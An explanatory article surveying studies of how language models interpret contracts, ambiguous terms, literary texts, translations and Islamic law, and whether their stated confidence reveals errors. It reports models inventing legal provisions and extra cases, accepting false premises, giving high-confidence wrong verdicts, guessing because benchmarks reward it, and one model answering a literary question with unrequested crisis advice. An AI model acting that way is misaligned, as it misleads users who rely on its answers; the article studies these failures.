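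In the bottle dispute, the tea company told its supplier to expect an order for 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause required the company to pay for stock held because of the company's forecasts. Most of the lawyers who got this wrong thought that only a signed purchase order would bind the company, which is a common arrangement but not the one in this contract. The models did better, but none of the 84 runs that got the main answer right also answered a follow-up question about the price correctly. Nearly all chose the price printed prominently near the start of the contract.

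Arbel and Hoffman then tested the models on 119 recent contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. The models were right 87% of the time. They did best on standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on heavily negotiated terms such as indemnification, where one side agrees to cover the other's losses (61%). They scored 94% when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market practice, but only 60% when it didn't. This split is approximate because a model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual.

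All six models gave wrong answers on the same five contracts, each of which had a clause that reversed the usual rule. One licence, for example, let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking the owner. The models also tended to choose the same wrong answer, as they had on the Colombian law questions. Agreement among several models is therefore weakest as evidence when a deal is unusual, which is also when a user most needs a second opinion.

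Arbel and Hoffman point out that 60% is still higher than any human group's score, but the comparison is not sound because the people never saw the rewritten contracts or the 119 new ones. We don't know from this experiment whether lawyers would have scored much lower than 60% on unusual clauses, or higher.

### Whether predicting a clause answers the objection

This experiment answers part of the criticism. Grimmelmann and colleagues had said that nobody could check such methods against the truth, but this task has a checkable answer, and models do very well on it. Their answers were also consistent across different models, settings and orderings of the options, which helps address the reliability gap.

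The experiment shows that models can predict what parties *wrote*, which narrows the epistemic gap only for that kind of question. Uncovering a hidden clause would not have helped in *Snell*, where everyone could read the word "landscaping" and the dispute was over how far it extended. The experiment also does not test ordinary meaning in a statute, which depends on the public's understanding rather than a private bargain.

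The hidden-clause test fits best where a contract is silent on some event and a court has to fill the gap. Even there, the parties had agreed on the hidden clauses, whereas real contracts are sometimes silent because the parties could not agree and chose to sign anyway. Arbel and Hoffman accept that in such cases there is no shared intention to recover. They believe that most live disputes are of the kind their test covers, but call this a guess.

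The disputes that reach court may also be harder than the ones in the test. Parties tend to settle when the outcome is predictable, so a larger share of the cases that go to court involve odd contracts or unforeseen events. Judging from the averages, only about 22 of the 119 test clauses were unusual. If half had been, the same models would have scored about 77% instead of 87%, assuming the clauses were otherwise equally hard.

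Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side could submit a model's prediction as evidence, rather than having models decide cases. Each side would disclose the model, its version, the exact question and the settings, so that the other side can run its own. Companies could also name a model in the contract, before either knows which answer it will want, so that neither can pick a favourable model later. The chosen model could still be wrong about an unusual deal, and a tenant or employee given a standard form would have little say in the choice.

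A chatbot asked about a contract may describe the usual terms instead of the ones in that contract. A question such as "Can I end this lease early?" can lead to this mistake if the lease doesn't clearly answer it. It helps to ask which sentence supports the answer, and then to read that sentence. If no sentence supports it, the chatbot is predicting what such leases normally say.

### When the wording really is unclear

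In some disputes, ordinary speakers disagree about what a term means, and the accurate answer is that it is unclear. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe how a model asked such a question can choose one of the term's several legitimate meanings without the debate through which people would normally settle it. They call this *ambiguity collapse*.

In one of their examples, a statute required an Iowa school district in 2023 to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. Whether a passage depicts a sex act can be a matter of judgement, and a list of titles to remove does not show which ones were borderline.

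Judges and officials routinely settle unclear terms, but a court gives reasons under its own name, and the loser can appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that models differ because they settle terms with little effort and on a very large scale, and because people tend to treat the reply as final. They accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful, and that the choice is harmful only in some cases.

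Ignoring ambiguity can change the result of an insurance dispute, because American courts commonly interpret an ambiguous policy term against the insurer that wrote it. Suppose 55% of speakers would say that a policy does not cover a loss and 45% would say that it does. A chatbot that answers "not covered" agrees with the majority, but the policyholder might well win because the split suggests that the term is ambiguous. Researchers scored GPT-4 on how well it predicted the majority view, which does not measure how well it would predict the outcome of such a dispute.

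Some evidence suggests that models understate how much people disagree. In tests on the 138 insurance disputes, an early model, InstructGPT, predicted more agreement among people than there was, though showing it a few worked examples reduced the problem. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the paper behind the Duke comparison of what chatbots and people consider reasonable, found that models' answers varied less than people's across 25 legal questions. The models also leaned towards governments and companies. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer 94% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

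People in the insurance study could choose "can't decide", but the models had to answer yes or no. A chatbot in normal use can explain that a term has two plausible meanings, but these results do not show how often it would. Users also cannot count on longer reasoning to separate clear terms from doubtful ones. Wardas (2026), in *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, found that reasoning models' performance declined when they classified clauses from German employment contracts.

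Waldon and his co-authors suggest asking models for arguments for and against an interpretation instead of asking for a verdict. A policyholder could ask for the best case that the policy covers the loss and the best case that it does not. This can bring up a meaning that a one-sided answer would have left out. It can't show that the term is ambiguous, because a model can also write a fluent argument for a hopeless reading. Someone still has to judge whether both arguments are plausible. If much money depends on the answer, a lawyer who knows how local courts have treated the term should make that judgment.

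## Expert grading of literary and linguistic readings

Literature teachers judge how plausible an interpretation is whenever they mark an essay. Two teachers may read a poem differently and still agree that one student argued well and another misquoted the text. Researchers have begun to grade language models similarly, by having experts mark what a model writes about a passage.

### Grading without a single right answer

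Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, argue that agreeing with an interpretation is different from judging it to be well supported. They suggest that experts answer three questions separately:

- Does the response contain identifiable errors, such as invented evidence or a remark credited to the wrong person?
- How well does it connect accurate evidence and context to its reading, and how does it deal with alternatives?
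- How plausible is the reading?

One example is Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader might connect the heavenly image to her failing health and approaching death, while another might enjoy the comedy of imagining her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. The text supports both readings, and both can be right. But the phrase comes from the Book of Revelation, so an answer that traced it to Genesis would be wrong whichever reading it favoured. An answer that ignored the ordinary streets the narrator goes on to describe would be incomplete.

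The scheme is only a proposal, and Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability still needs testing. But it separates facts that anyone with the book can check, such as who speaks a line and what happens just before it, from judgments about which defensible reading is better.

### Seventeen models and 236 questions

The broadest recent test is *The LALA Benchmark* by Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026). Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote 236 open-ended questions about language, logic and literature, with an ideal answer to each. Six of these experts graded the answers of 17 models. An answer scored 0 for little or no successful analysis, 1 for substantial analysis that was incomplete or partly wrong, and 2 for a satisfactory analysis that covered the required points. When a literary question had several reasonable readings, the graders looked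 for the points the question's writer considered necessary.

Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available marks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. Answers could earn partial credit, so, as with the Vals AI scores, these figures are not the share of answers that were right. A model could score 72% by getting no marks on more than a quarter of its answers and full marks on the rest, or by getting some marks on every answer but losing some on more than half.

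Literary questions were harder than most. The 17 models averaged 35.1% on literary analysis, compared with 45.3% on logic. They averaged 25.4% on 20 questions that mostly tested whether a model would detect a misleading premise or altered wording.

These averages understate what a leading chatbot can do. Two of the 17 models were *base models*, which have had only pretraining, and they scored under 3% overall. If they did equally badly on literary questions, the other fifteen averaged about 40%. Several of those fifteen were small models.

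The graders also marked each skill that a question tested, such as explaining an irony. The three leading models earned full credit on 52.5% of these marks for questions about texts, a category that includes literary analysis, compared with 73.3% for logic questions.

### Relevant answers that leave out most of the analysis

Foster and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol as an automated judge. It graded the models' answers to reworded versions of the questions, scoring relevance, accuracy and coverage separately.

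| Type of question | Relevance | Accuracy | Coverage of the ideal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary analysis | 83.7% | 36.9% | 27.6% |
| Misleading premises and altered wording | 85.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |

(These too are average marks, not shares of correct statements.)

A reader can quickly tell whether an answer is relevant by checking that it names the right characters and discusses the lines in question. Judging accuracy means going back to the text, and sometimes to a dictionary of older English. Coverage is the hardest to judge because the reader would need to know what a full answer contains. Models score highest on relevance, which is the easiest quality to see but a poor guide to accuracy and coverage. The Colombian legal test suggested the same pattern.

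Sol graded more strictly than the experts, giving the literary answers 26.0% overall compared with the experts' 35.1%. Its marks for accuracy and coverage may therefore be somewhat low, but this strictness could hardly explain a 47-point gap between relevance and accuracy.

### Othello before the jealousy

One question quotes Othello on Desdemona: "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee". He adds that when he stops loving her, "Chaos is come again". The model has to explain how the speech demonstrates his jealous suspicions.

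According to the ideal answer, Othello has no suspicions at this point. It cites the eighteenth-century critic Samuel Johnson, who explained that "wretch" was then a term of the fondest tenderness, so the speech shows how completely Othello loves Desdemona. A model that associates *Othello* with jealousy, and doesn't account for where the speech comes in the play, can easily write a persuasive paragraph that misreads the speech as jealous.

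The 17 models earned 10 of the 34 available marks on this question (29.4%), so at least seven scored zero and at most five got full marks. When the models answered reworded versions, Sol gave them only 8.5% of the marks.

The ideal answer is slightly too simple, because a critic could argue that the mention of chaos carries some unease. A few lines earlier, Iago has already muttered that he doesn't like seeing Cassio leave Desdemona. But the critic would have to argue for that reading from the scene, and it is much weaker than the claim in the question, which treats the jealousy as established.

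A reader can catch this error by reading the scene up to the speech. Asking what Othello feels for Desdemona here, without assuming jealousy, may also help. False premises caused few errors in the 2024 audit of legal products, so they may be more dangerous when they fit what everybody knows about a subject, as jealousy fits *Othello*.

### Hamlet as a chatbot

Another question presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style and format of a chatbot's reply. The models had to explain how the new style changed the speech's meaning and turned it into a parody. All 17 models scored zero. Sol then marked 170 answers to reworded versions of the question and gave two answers partial credit and the rest none.

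When Sol tried the question itself, it took the altered speech as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. That is a reasonable precaution if a stranger really is in distress, but it doesn't answer the literary question. Sol's response, and the fact that every model failed, suggest that the question may not have made clear what its author wanted, though the models also failed on the reworded versions.

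Foster and colleagues describe a recurring error in which models give a familiar interpretation without closely following the text's wording. Models made a similar mistake with contracts, predicting the usual clause where the parties had agreed to the opposite. In both cases, models are least reliable where the text departs from what one would expect, and those places tend to interest close readers most.

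Models can also give only one meaning where the text allows two. In one short dialogue, a speaker announces a great deal of backstory, and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and full credit required both readings. DeepSeek R1 described the listener as impatient and not wanting to hear the backstory, while Gemini described a friendly listener who wanted to hear everything. Someone who asked only one of them would have got a confident account of a mood the dialogue doesn't establish. Asking both would have revealed the ambiguity, although models often make the same mistake.

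### How far to trust the grades

No people took the LALA test, so nobody knows what a literature graduate would have scored. One expert wrote each ideal answer, and another expert might have required different points. About 50 of the ideal answers were only examples of a correct response. Only one person graded each of the models' answers, so Foster and colleagues could not measure how often the graders would have agreed. The graders could also see which model had written each answer.

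Some questions contained deliberate traps or typing errors. These questions test a useful ability, but they make the average score a poor estimate of how often a model misreads a passage when asked a straightforward question. All three leading companies also have newer models now.

The ranking of the models is the most reliable result. The experts and Sol ranked 13 of the 17 models in the same place and differed by no more than two places on the rest, despite marking different sets of answers. Their scores on individual questions differed much more. The experts gave the models 88% of the available marks on one literary question, where Sol gave 2%, and no marks on another question, where Sol gave 47%. Rewording may have changed the meaning of some questions. For example, a "Miltonic sonnet", which has a particular form, became a sonnet "inspired by Milton". The Hamlet result is more reliable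 than most because the two sets of marks almost match.

A weaker judge can mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. In one question, Rob gives Jane a gardener's telephone number while wearing a bright, funky shirt. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke relies on "number" also meaning an eye-catching garment. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, explained that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener, although there is no record in the story. Qwen3 14B, a small model that served as a second judge, gave this explanation full marks, while Sol gave it zero. A hurried human reader could make the same mistake as Qwen, since the answer describes a double meaning involving a number.

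### Choosing a reading from a list

An earlier test, *KRISTEVA* (2025), used multiple choice to avoid the difficulties of marking essays. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues made 1,331 questions from 49 student essays for an introductory literature course at the University of Texas at Austin. They discarded essays with grades below 80%, used GPT-4o to extract the students' observations as correct answers, and had another model write most of the wrong options. The questions covered 11 tasks, from spotting a stylistic feature to explaining how it relates to the work's historical context.

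The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, and Sui and colleagues report that they trailed experienced readers on 10 of the 11 tasks. That comparison uses the best of three human readers on each task. The readers, all doctoral students in the humanities, averaged 65.6% overall, lower than seven of the models, so a typical reader was about level with the best models. One reader scored 74.7%, higher than any model, and beat the best model on eight tasks.

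The human scores come from a small sample of the questions, and two of the readers found the format hard to get used to. Some of the questions may also have had no firm answer. Most models scored above 90% on finding where a named feature occurs, but none did much better than the 33% expected from guessing when ranking which piece of context mattered most to a passage. The human average on that ranking task was 25%. Models and people both found metaphors easily, but the people also disagreed about how much a metaphor matters. None of these models is current, so the pattern across tasks is more useful than the total scores.

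### Finding the line a critic had in mind

A critic who makes a claim about a novel usually supports it with a quotation. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) removed the quotation from 292 passages of published criticism, gave each model the full text of the novel and asked it to supply the missing quotation. The task tests interpretation, but a computer can score it by comparing the model's answer with the quotation the critic used.

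Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right quotation 64.7% of the time when asked to explain its choice first. One of the researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had read the novels, attempted 40 of the passages and got 55% (50% in the paper's abstract). Gemini got 62.5% on the same passages. The difference of three passages is too small to show that Gemini reads better than the researcher. Gemini took about 45 seconds a passage, compared with 12 minutes for the researcher.

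In one passage, a critic complains that Roger Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, came "out of melodrama". The researcher hesitated between a description of his uneven shoulders and one of a "writhing horror" that twists across his face like a snake. The critic chose the second, which has the exaggerated movement and emotion of melodrama. Gemini, o3 and GPT-4.1 all picked the shoulders. Their choice looks plausible because it also describes his appearance, which the critic mentions. Its weakness is clear only in comparison with the better passage.

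A passage on *Frankenstein* shows why the scores may be too low. The critic discusses Elizabeth's speech in defence of Justine, a servant on trial for murder, and the jury's failure to listen. The researcher and Gemini both chose the sentence that describes the public's hostile reaction to the speech. Both were marked wrong because the critic had quoted a line about Frankenstein's own gloomy thoughts, although many teachers would have accepted their answer.

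Gemini's quotations were about three times as long as the critics', even though the instructions set a limit of five sentences. The researcher's were about twice as long as the critics'. A longer extract is more likely to contain the right words, but the reader has to work out which of them support the claim. Someone checking a chatbot's interpretation could ask for the shortest phrase that supports it, find that phrase in the book and read the page around it.

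### Ancient, religious and Chinese texts

Readers depend on a model even more when they can't read the original. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. At least two specialists checked each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then settled their disagreements. They started from 100 and took off points for each error in proportion to the length of the passage:

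score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) ÷ words

The translations averaged 95.2 on *On Mixtures*, a work of medical theory with two published English translations. They averaged 79.9 on a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Two recipe passages full of rare terms caused most of the difference, and one ChatGPT translation scored zero. Without those two passages, the average for the recipe book was 91.4. Rare vocabulary seems to have lowered scores more than the lack of an earlier translation, much as rare facts did in the Colombian test.

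A translation can score well and still contain a dangerous mistake. In a 250-word passage, one critical error costs 10 points, so a translation with no other faults would score 90 and pass. Zainaldin and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter rule for users who cannot check the Greek, under which any critical error means failure. This raised the failure rate from 3% to 13% for *On Mixtures* and from 37% to 57% for the recipe book. The stricter figures are the right ones for anyone who would act on a translation they can't check. All these figures come from 2025 models, and newer models may do better.

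In *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) had six poets grade GPT-4's interpretations of 48 of the poets' own recent poems. Average marks ranged from 74 to 89 out of 100, depending on the aspect of the poem and its type. The poets agreed with the model's choice of the most poetic line in only 20 of the 48 poems. GPT-4 handled comparisons well if they used a word such as "like", but much less well otherwise.

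No one had published criticism of these poems for the model to repeat, which makes the result more impressive. But a poet's intention is only one standard, and many critics would deny that it settles what a poem means. The model also dates from early 2024. Wang and colleagues had four other models grade the same interpretations, and these gave higher grades than the poets did. For the content of the 40 more typical poems, the poets gave an average of 80 and the models gave 92 to 95. In LALA, Sol gave lower grades than the human experts, so automated grades can be too high or too low.

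*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions drawn from 38 works and seven schools of Islamic law. The models could not consult the books, and the best got 67.7% right, according to an automated judge whose marks largely agreed with two experts' marks on a sample. No model reached 60% on any of the three kinds of task that required exact knowledge of a text, such as listing the conditions of a contract. On four kinds that called for broader reasoning, the best scores were between 80% and 88%, though some of these kinds had very few questions. A model may therefore discuss a rule's purpose sensibly but get the rule wrong.

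One question concerned a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. It asked for the eight conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa required a valid contract to state, but he required only six. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, then repeated the mistake by advising the user to confirm "the exact 8 conditions" in the legal sources. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of such false premises, and the worst accepted 86%.

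Vague or missing references are a bigger obstacle to checking a chatbot's religious answers than invented sources. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that they were also considerably more common. Answers used phrases such as "scholars have said" without naming anyone, or cited a saying of the Prophet without the collection and number needed to find it. Readers can discover that a reference is false by looking it up, which they can't do when an answer names no source. They can ask the chatbot for the book, chapter and number, and should treat the claim as unsupported until they have found the passage.

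## Whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong

A reader who can't look up an answer may hope to tell from the chatbot's response whether it is wrong. The chatbot can hedge, put a number on its confidence, decline to answer or give a different reply when asked again. These signals help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

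To measure how well calibrated a model is, researchers group its answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives ten answers at two levels of confidence (the numbers are invented).

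| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.30 |

The calibration error is (5/10 × 0.30) + (5/10 × 0.30) = 0.30, which is poor. Comparing the overall averages would have hidden this, because the model's average confidence was 70% and it got seven out of ten right. The formula uses the size of each gap, not its direction, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another.

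A model can be well calibrated without helping a reader decide which answers to check. If it reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten answers above score about 0.38, which means the wrong ones tended to have higher confidence, so a reader would do better to check the confident answers.

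### Confident verdicts on Indian contract law

In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 short disputes about Indian contract law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). They used the versions that ordinary people in India use: ChatGPT's website (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web. Most of the disputes came from decided cases, with names, dates and places removed so that the chatbots could not recognise them. The researchers told each chatbot to act as a senior jurist equal to a Supreme Court judge, and to give a definitive verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

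| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 53 (88.3%) | 46 (76.7%) | 41 (68.3%) |
| Average stated confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Wrong, with confidence of 9 or more | 4 (6.7%) | 9 (15.0%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The last row, calculated by subtraction from the others, shows that the scores would have helped little. A user who checked only the answers with confidence below 9 would have found three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's 19.

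The 31.7% is a share of all 60 cases. The error rate among confident answers alone is at least as high, because its total leaves out any less confident answers. If a score of 9.1 is treated as 91%, Meta AI's average confidence was about 23 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 11 points for Perplexity and 6 for ChatGPT. This conversion is rough, since the prompt didn't define what a 9 meant.

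The prompt may have inflated the confidence scores. John and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model for a definitive verdict as a supreme court judge pushes it to sound certain. After the last dispute, Meta AI also invented 30 more and gave each a verdict, a legal authority and a high confidence score. Those scores can't have measured how well it knew the cases. They suggest that the model gave a score partly because the answer format called for one.

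### When the law has changed

All three chatbots did worst on the last ten disputes, most of which concerned a 2018 change to Indian law on *specific performance*. Specific performance is a court order to carry out a contract, such as a sale of land, rather than pay compensation for breaking it. Judges used to have discretion to refuse such an order. The amendment made it the normal remedy, with exceptions.

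John and colleagues suggest that the chatbots fell back on the old rule because so many older judgments apply it, a problem they call "precedent overfitting". The amendment was years old by 2026, so the models' training text probably included it, along with far more text applying the old rule. Their explanation would also account for the models' high confidence in their wrong answers, since a model would thoroughly learn a rule that courts had repeated for decades. The errors would then resemble those in the hidden-clause experiment, where models predicted the usual contract term when the parties had agreed to the opposite.

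The evidence for this explanation is weak. ChatGPT got 70% of the ten disputes right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, compared with 92%, 80% and 72% of the other fifty. But each got only one more case right in the previous group, which covered damages and contract terms. At least one of the ten, on whether a deadline is essential in a property sale, was a control that did not depend on the amendment.

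The paper describes two errors in detail, and neither is a simple application of the old law. In one dispute, a buyer hired someone else to complete a deal without first notifying the seller who had broken it. The amended statute requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. The other dispute depended on whether the amendment covers contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it does not, then recalled that judgment in 2024, so the right answer was that the point is unsettled. Meta AI treated it as settled and gave its confidence as 10 out of 10. The demand for a definitive verdict made it harder to answer "unsettled", but people often ask chatbots for a straight answer too.

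A reader could have caught the invented notice period by opening the current statute. The recalled judgment is harder to catch, because someone who looked it up might find a real Supreme Court decision that says what the chatbot claimed.

### Whether students noticed

The paper's title also asks whether students know when legal AI is wrong. In the second phase, the researchers asked 380 undergraduate law students in India ten questions about their own habits. They did not show the students any of the chatbots' verdicts, so we can't tell from this survey whether students know when a verdict is wrong.

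About 79% of the students said they had seen a fake case citation from an AI tool, including 42% who had seen several. Those who had seen several rated how often they checked AI answers at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after an AI tool has misled them. The reverse is just as plausible, since students who check more will find more fakes, and some who reported never seeing one may have missed it. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

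The students were a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students generally. They also rated their own checking and may have overstated it. Noticing a fake citation is also a different skill from noticing that a confident verdict is based on a recalled judgment.

### When the right answer is not on the list

A model should also be able to report that none of the options is suitable. Demir tested this in the experiment described earlier by replacing the correct holding in some questions with a similar one from another case, so that the right answer was "none of these". In the other 3,644 questions, the correct holding was still listed and "none of these" was wrong.

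In one question, a court cited *In re Bernal* in declining to introduce a remedy that only looked better in hindsight. Without the real holding among the choices, all six chatbot-style models chose a holding about a remedy that somebody had not pursued in time. That holding is about the same general subject, and a hurried reader might accept it too.

Demir also tested four *decision models*, a new kind of product that uses a language model to give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows three chatbot-style models followed by two decision models.

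| Model | Correct on the ordinary test | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Accuracy on the ordinary test is a poor guide to what a model does when the right answer is missing. Gemini and pplx-decider tied on the ordinary test, but pplx-decider chose a wrong holding far more often when none was right. Jev made the fewest unsupported choices but rejected about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. That might be a good trade for a lawyer, because an unnecessary "none" adds a few minutes of research, while a wrong citation can lead to sanctions.

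In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When no holding was right, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% in those wrong choices. Its calibration error was 0.29, about the same as in the invented example above, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Even so, rejecting every answer with confidence below 90% removed many of the wrong choices. An overconfident model can still be a little less confident when it is wrong, but a user would need questions with known answers to choose the cutoff.

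The experiment covers only one way for an authority to be missing. In practice, a case may have been overruled, come from the wrong state or never existed, and models may handle those situations better or worse.

### How often models guess

Some companies' models guess far more than others'. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, runs a test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that covers business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test has 3,000 open-answer questions, and the models can't use search or other tools.

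The test's "hallucination rate" looks only at questions the model failed to answer correctly, and counts the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time when it did not know a fact. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

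Someone reading a model's answer needs to know what share of the answers it gives are wrong. Astra's rate of 59% is not that share, which also depends on how much the model knows. For some models, the share can be estimated from the net score that Artificial Analysis publishes (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
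|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | about 4% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from rounded scores and could be off by a point or more. Those in the hallucination column could be off by about five.)

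Fable 5.2 had a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5, but its answers were more reliable because it got more questions right. Opus 5.5 got more questions right than Carbon, but its answers were about three times as likely to be wrong. So the best model for someone who will check every answer may not be the best for someone who can't. A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%.

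These rates can change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% and its successor's was 59%. The rates also vary with settings. Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. But overall reliability has improved greatly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version with the easiest questions removed.

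The figures measure recall of facts across six fields, only one of which is law. They do not measure how often a chatbot with web search guesses about a deadline, or whether a model's answer states that a contract term is unclear.

### Why guessing pays

Most of the tests developers compete on reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found this scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined.

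They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and taking off *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects to score:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. With a threshold of 50%, the same model should answer. A higher threshold calls for more caution, as higher stakes did in the earlier rule about when to check.

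Later training may also make a model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether it is right. In pretraining, a model does best when the probability it gives each possible continuation roughly matches how often that continuation occurs. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The charts use the model's internal probabilities, but a chatbot's users normally see only its words, and the confidence those words express may be a poor match for the probabilities.

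The argument shows that guessing raises test scores, but it doesn't show how much of any product's guessing comes from efforts to raise those scores. It is consistent with the large differences between companies, since a rate of 4% shows that frequent guessing is not inevitable. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose newest flagship model still guesses more than half the time when it doesn't know the answer. At least one ranking has begun to change its scoring. The hallucination rate now makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis' overall index, although accuracy on the same test makes up 10%.

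### Hedges and repeated answers

Few users ask a chatbot for a confidence score, so most can judge its confidence only from its wording. In the test by Sadi and colleagues described earlier, about three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, so someone who checked only the hedged answers would have missed those errors. The test used general factual questions, and this figure alone does not show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. That also depends on how often right answers are hedged.

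Asking a model the same question again can reveal that it is guessing, even when its wording doesn't show it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 hard legal questions from real cases, each asking which of two parties should win. Leading models of the time sometimes picked different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

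If a model names one party as the winner in one answer and the other party in another, at least one of those answers is wrong. Answers that agree can also be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement among repeated answers with correctness in twelve combinations of model and test. The correlation was positive every time but never above 0.6. On a set of very hard science questions, two of the models were wrong about half the time even when at least 80% of their answers to a question agreed.

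On easier material, a model's stated confidence was a better guide to whether its answer was right than agreement among repeated answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, close to the perfect score of 1. Agreement with three further answers scored only 0.765 and 0.790, and for six of the 17 errors, all three further answers agreed with the wrong answer. These figures are rough because there were few errors. Rewording the request for confidence also moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

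The trivia result may not hold for legal questions. A model's confidence may be noticeably lower on an obscure trivia answer, but an outdated legal rule can be as familiar to the model as a current one, so its confidence may not drop. This explanation would fit the Indian results, although none of these studies tested both kinds of question on the same models.

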